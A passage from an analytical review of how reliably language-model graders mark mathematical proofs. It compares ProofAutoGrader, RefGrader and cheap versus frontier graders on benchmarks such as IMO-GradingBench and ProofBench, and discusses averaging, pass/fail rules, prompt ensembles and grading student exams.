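ProofAutoGrader's individual marks may be better than that, but a correlation of 0.96 can't establish it. The correlation on the advanced problems also depends heavily on one system. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at the IMO scored 65.7%, the next best scored 37.6%, and most systems scored below 21%. The top system accounts for about 60% of the variance in the human averages, so a grader could achieve a fairly high correlation just by recognizing that its proofs were much better.

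Luong and colleagues also compared the averages for 170 internal systems from their IMO project, and the correlation fell to 0.87. If those systems were closer in ability than the public models, the formula predicts a lower correlation even if the marking was equally accurate.

A high correlation does rule out the serious problem of grader errors that depend on who wrote the proof. The formula assumes there are no such errors. In the USAMO check, o3-mini marked 24 proofs per model, nearly as many as the 30 here, but its correlation was only 0.18. Its errors varied from model to model, and averaging over more proofs by the same model can't remove such errors.

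When a grader is used to measure progress, a new system may write proofs in a style that the grader hasn't been checked on. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system that solves competition problems with off-the-shelf models. Most of its reported scores come from an automatic grader, but human experts also marked one full run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro, without seeing the grader's scores. The two sets of scores were highly consistent.

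The MathArena team's combined marks for the 2026 USAMO nearly matched the marks after human review, which is also encouraging. But these are totals for the whole contest, so a mark that is too high on one problem can cancel one that is too low on another.

### Marks for single proofs

Luong and colleagues also compared ProofAutoGrader's marks with human marks on each of the 840 proofs by the 14 public models. The grader most often confused the two lowest categories, incorrect (0) and partial (1), which changes a mark by only one point and barely affects a model's average. It also tended to mark too high. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human checking when individual marks matter.

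Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, ran ProofAutoGrader on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-marked proofs from the same project, split roughly equally between correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. The grader chose the right category for 56.1% of the proofs, and its mean absolute error was 17.8% of full marks, or about 1.25 points out of 7.

Luong and colleagues had tested several models on these proofs without a reference or guidelines:

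| Grader | Right category | MAE in points out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 2.1 |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version) | 50.2% | 1.3 |
| o3 | 54.0% | 1.4 |

Even a system that could write gold-medal proofs put only half of these proofs in the right category. But it had the smallest mean absolute error, so its mistakes were less serious than o3's.

Luong and colleagues say these results look so much worse than ProofAutoGrader's correlations because the graders lacked the reference solution and guidelines, and because their marks weren't averaged over 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues gave the grader both documents but assessed it on single proofs, and it still got 44% of the categories wrong. Most of the apparent reliability must therefore come from averaging, though the documents probably help too. If Zhang and colleagues ran ProofAutoGrader on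 Gemini 2.5 Pro, as in the original study, the documents raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points and cut its error by about 0.9 points.

Human markers also disagree on scales like this. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level proof problems, several people marked the answers to 43 questions from 0 to 3. They gave the same mark in 56.2% of 144 comparisons, almost exactly ProofAutoGrader's rate. The similar rates don't show that ProofAutoGrader is as good as a person, because research proofs are harder to judge than competition proofs and the scales differ. One step on the 0–3 scale is a modest disagreement, whereas the step from partial to almost correct on ProofAutoGrader's scale is five points.

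Rewriting the grader helped only slightly. Zhang and colleagues had a self-modifying AI system revise ProofAutoGrader over 200 rounds. Its accuracy in choosing the right category rose from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full set, but its MAE fell only from 17.8% to 17.5%. Its remaining mistakes must therefore have been larger on average.

A smaller sample can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. On the test proofs that Zhang and colleagues held back for final evaluation, the original ProofAutoGrader had an accuracy of 67%, 11 points higher than on the full set.

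### The same scheme in different hands

Two graders can disagree about partial credit even when they use the same marking scheme. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses the RefGrader method, which writes a marking scheme for each known approach to a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the same proofs with the same schemes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks were 0.34 points higher on average.

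The average doesn't show that the two models use the scale differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave partial credit to work that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 0, but was also less likely to give a 7. Subtracting 0.34 from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks would therefore make those for complete proofs less accurate. On 90 human-marked proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed better with the human marks on every measure.

The study also tried Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a smaller model. When the model marked each proof once, about 8 of its 90 marks were far from the human mark, which was too many for the researchers' purposes. When it marked each proof several times, it was about as accurate as the published RefGrader method. Combining it with the Gemini graders raised the correlation with human marks above 0.8.

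If two groups publish marks for their models' proofs, one using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and the other using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first group's model could appear about a third of a point better per problem solely because of the grader. Sharing the marking scheme doesn't fix this, so both groups need to use the same grader.

### Passing or failing with only a reference

Pass/fail marking should be easier than marking on a finer scale. In Grayzel's test of pass/fail marking with a reference solution but no marking scheme, cheap graders mostly did about as well as expensive ones. The exception was Gemma-4-31B, which matched the human marks on 79.5% of the 200 proofs. Marking these proofs cost \$0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and \$32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

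Grayzel then ran the three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, with a pass mark of 6, and tried two ways of combining their verdicts. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the other figures in the table, is the average of recall and the share of proofs failed by humans that the grader also failed.

| Grader | Pass/fail agreement | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
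| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.2% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 71.6% | 88.9% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 64.0% | 95.3% | 84% |
| At least two of three pass | 86.3% | 74.4% | 91.2% | 87% |
| All three pass | 87.9% | 85.5% | 77.7% | 85% |
| Fail everything | 65.9% | – | 0% | 50% |

Requiring all three models to pass a proof gives the highest precision, but human markers had failed 45 of the 310 proofs that passed this way, about one in seven. The rule also rejects 76 of the 341 proofs that human markers passed.

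People had given 32 of the 45 wrongly passed proofs a 4 or 5. The graders couldn't give those marks because their scale had only 0, 1, 6 and 7, so a proof worth 5 had to get either 1, which is far too harsh, or 6, which passes. Only 13 of the 310 passed proofs, or about 4%, had a human mark of 3 or below. The strict rule is therefore fairly good at keeping out worthless proofs, but much less reliable at separating a small slip from a real gap.

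Some of the human marks may also be debatable. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 re-mark 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the human marker on 22 and with the cheap graders on 18. Its explanations often depended on a technical question, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A marking scheme could settle that question in advance, though a reference solution might not mention it.

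Results for individual models didn't carry over well from IMO-GradingBench to ProofBench. With the same prompt, Gemma went from the worst of the three models to the best, agreeing with the experts on 90.3% of the ProofBench proofs. DeepSeek's recall fell from 81% to 61%, meaning it rejected about two in five of the good proofs.

Combining the graders had a more stable effect. On ProofBench, requiring all three to pass a proof again gave higher precision than a majority vote (89% against 79%) and lower recall (59% against 82%). The better rule depends on whether it is worse to accept a flawed proof or to reject a good one.

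### Whether the reference closes the gap

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found a larger difference between cheap and expensive graders. Their graders saw only the problem and the proof. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the small models were less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row.

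Grayzel credits the reference with removing this gap, but several other differences between the two studies are big enough to explain it.

Reasoning effort is one factor. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest effort setting. On an exploratory sample, its agreement with people was 84% at that setting and 72% at minimal effort. This 12-point difference is larger than the gap that the reference is supposed to have closed. Naik and colleagues ran their small models at lower effort in the main experiment, and found that raising it improved the models' accuracy and consistency.

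The studies also measure different things, so a 10-point gap in one can't be compared directly with the absence of a gap in another. Gemma is 7 percentage points behind DeepSeek in pass/fail agreement on the full set of 1,000 proofs, but only about 2 points behind in balanced accuracy. The 2-point gap is smaller because balanced accuracy gives more weight to the relatively rare correct proofs, and Gemma passes nearly all of them.

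The studies also define a correct proof differently. For two of their three data sets, Naik and colleagues mainly counted a proof as correct only if its human mark was 7. A grader that passes a proof marked 6 is therefore counted as wrong in their main results for those sets, but as right in Grayzel's. The expensive models and the mix of proofs differed between the studies as well.

The choice of prompt could matter more than any of these. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts, and the one that asked for a strict step-by-step check lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3 percentage points, because the model rejected many correct proofs. A comparison that used only this prompt would badly underrate an excellent model as a grader.

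The NVIDIA group's results also give some reason to doubt that the reference made the difference. Without a marking scheme, GPT-OSS-120B had 74% precision and 79% recall on ProofBench. With a reference in Grayzel's test, it had 68% precision and 86% recall. It passed more of the good proofs but also more of the bad ones, so it isn't clear that it judged them better. The two tests also used different prompts and numbers of votes.

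Naik and colleagues closed most of the gap without a reference solution. They first examined flawed proofs that GPT-OSS-120B had accepted. In some cases, the model's assessment repeated a false step as correct. In others, the model filled in a missing argument and passed the proof as if the contestant had written that argument.

They then used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would prevent these errors. One of the resulting prompts uses the model's tendency to repair proofs by having it work out what changes a proof needs, then fail the proof if it needs any. Another has the model look for a counterexample to every stated lemma, which would have caught several of the false claims described in earlier sections.

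On 140 flawed proofs, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 with at least one of 12 prompts, but in only 108 with the strictest prompt alone. With strict prompts, the model also rejects many good proofs, so Naik and colleagues ran a second search for a set of prompts whose verdicts could be combined. The final version asks for 12 verdicts using eight different prompts, and passes a proof if at least eight are favourable.

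On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the expensive models. Twelve verdicts from the best single prompt didn't work as well, and neither did one long prompt containing all the instructions. The benefit seems to come from checking the proof in different ways. Similarly, averaging marks from different schemes worked better for RefGrader than repeating one scheme.

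A cheap grader may match an expensive one on pass/fail decisions if it has a reference solution, does more reasoning or uses a better set of checks.

### University proofs and exams

Averaging helps much less in a course. A researcher comparing models can average 30 or 60 marks for each, but a student may answer only seven exam questions, and every mark affects that student's result. The students in one class may also be closer in ability than the 14 public models are.

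The formula for correlations shows how much this matters. Take the same poor grader, with a random error of 2.5 points on each seven-point question. With 30 questions and the wide spread of the public models, its correlation with human marks was 0.96. With seven questions and students whose true averages have a standard deviation of one point, it falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1 + 6.25/7}} \approx 0.73.$$

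On the seven-question exam that Sapkota and Murshed studied, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with the human totals was even lower. The liberal prompt had a lower average error but ranked the students less accurately.

Machine graders tend to be lenient with model-written competition proofs, but the graders of this exam were too harsh at first. The strict prompt is the obvious cause, but the way the proofs were written may also have contributed. Language models produce tidy proofs that look complete even when they are wrong, while students under time pressure leave out steps and use imperfect notation. A grader influenced by presentation would mark the models too generously and the students too harshly, so a grader that has been checked only on model-written proofs needs to be checked on student proofs before it marks a class.

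QEDBench covers university mathematics, but its proofs also come from models rather than students. With the expert rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro's MAE was equivalent to about 0.9 points out of 7, close to o3's on ProofBench with both documents. But the QEDBench proofs were better, and an overly generous grader can give fewer undeserved marks when most of the proofs are good.
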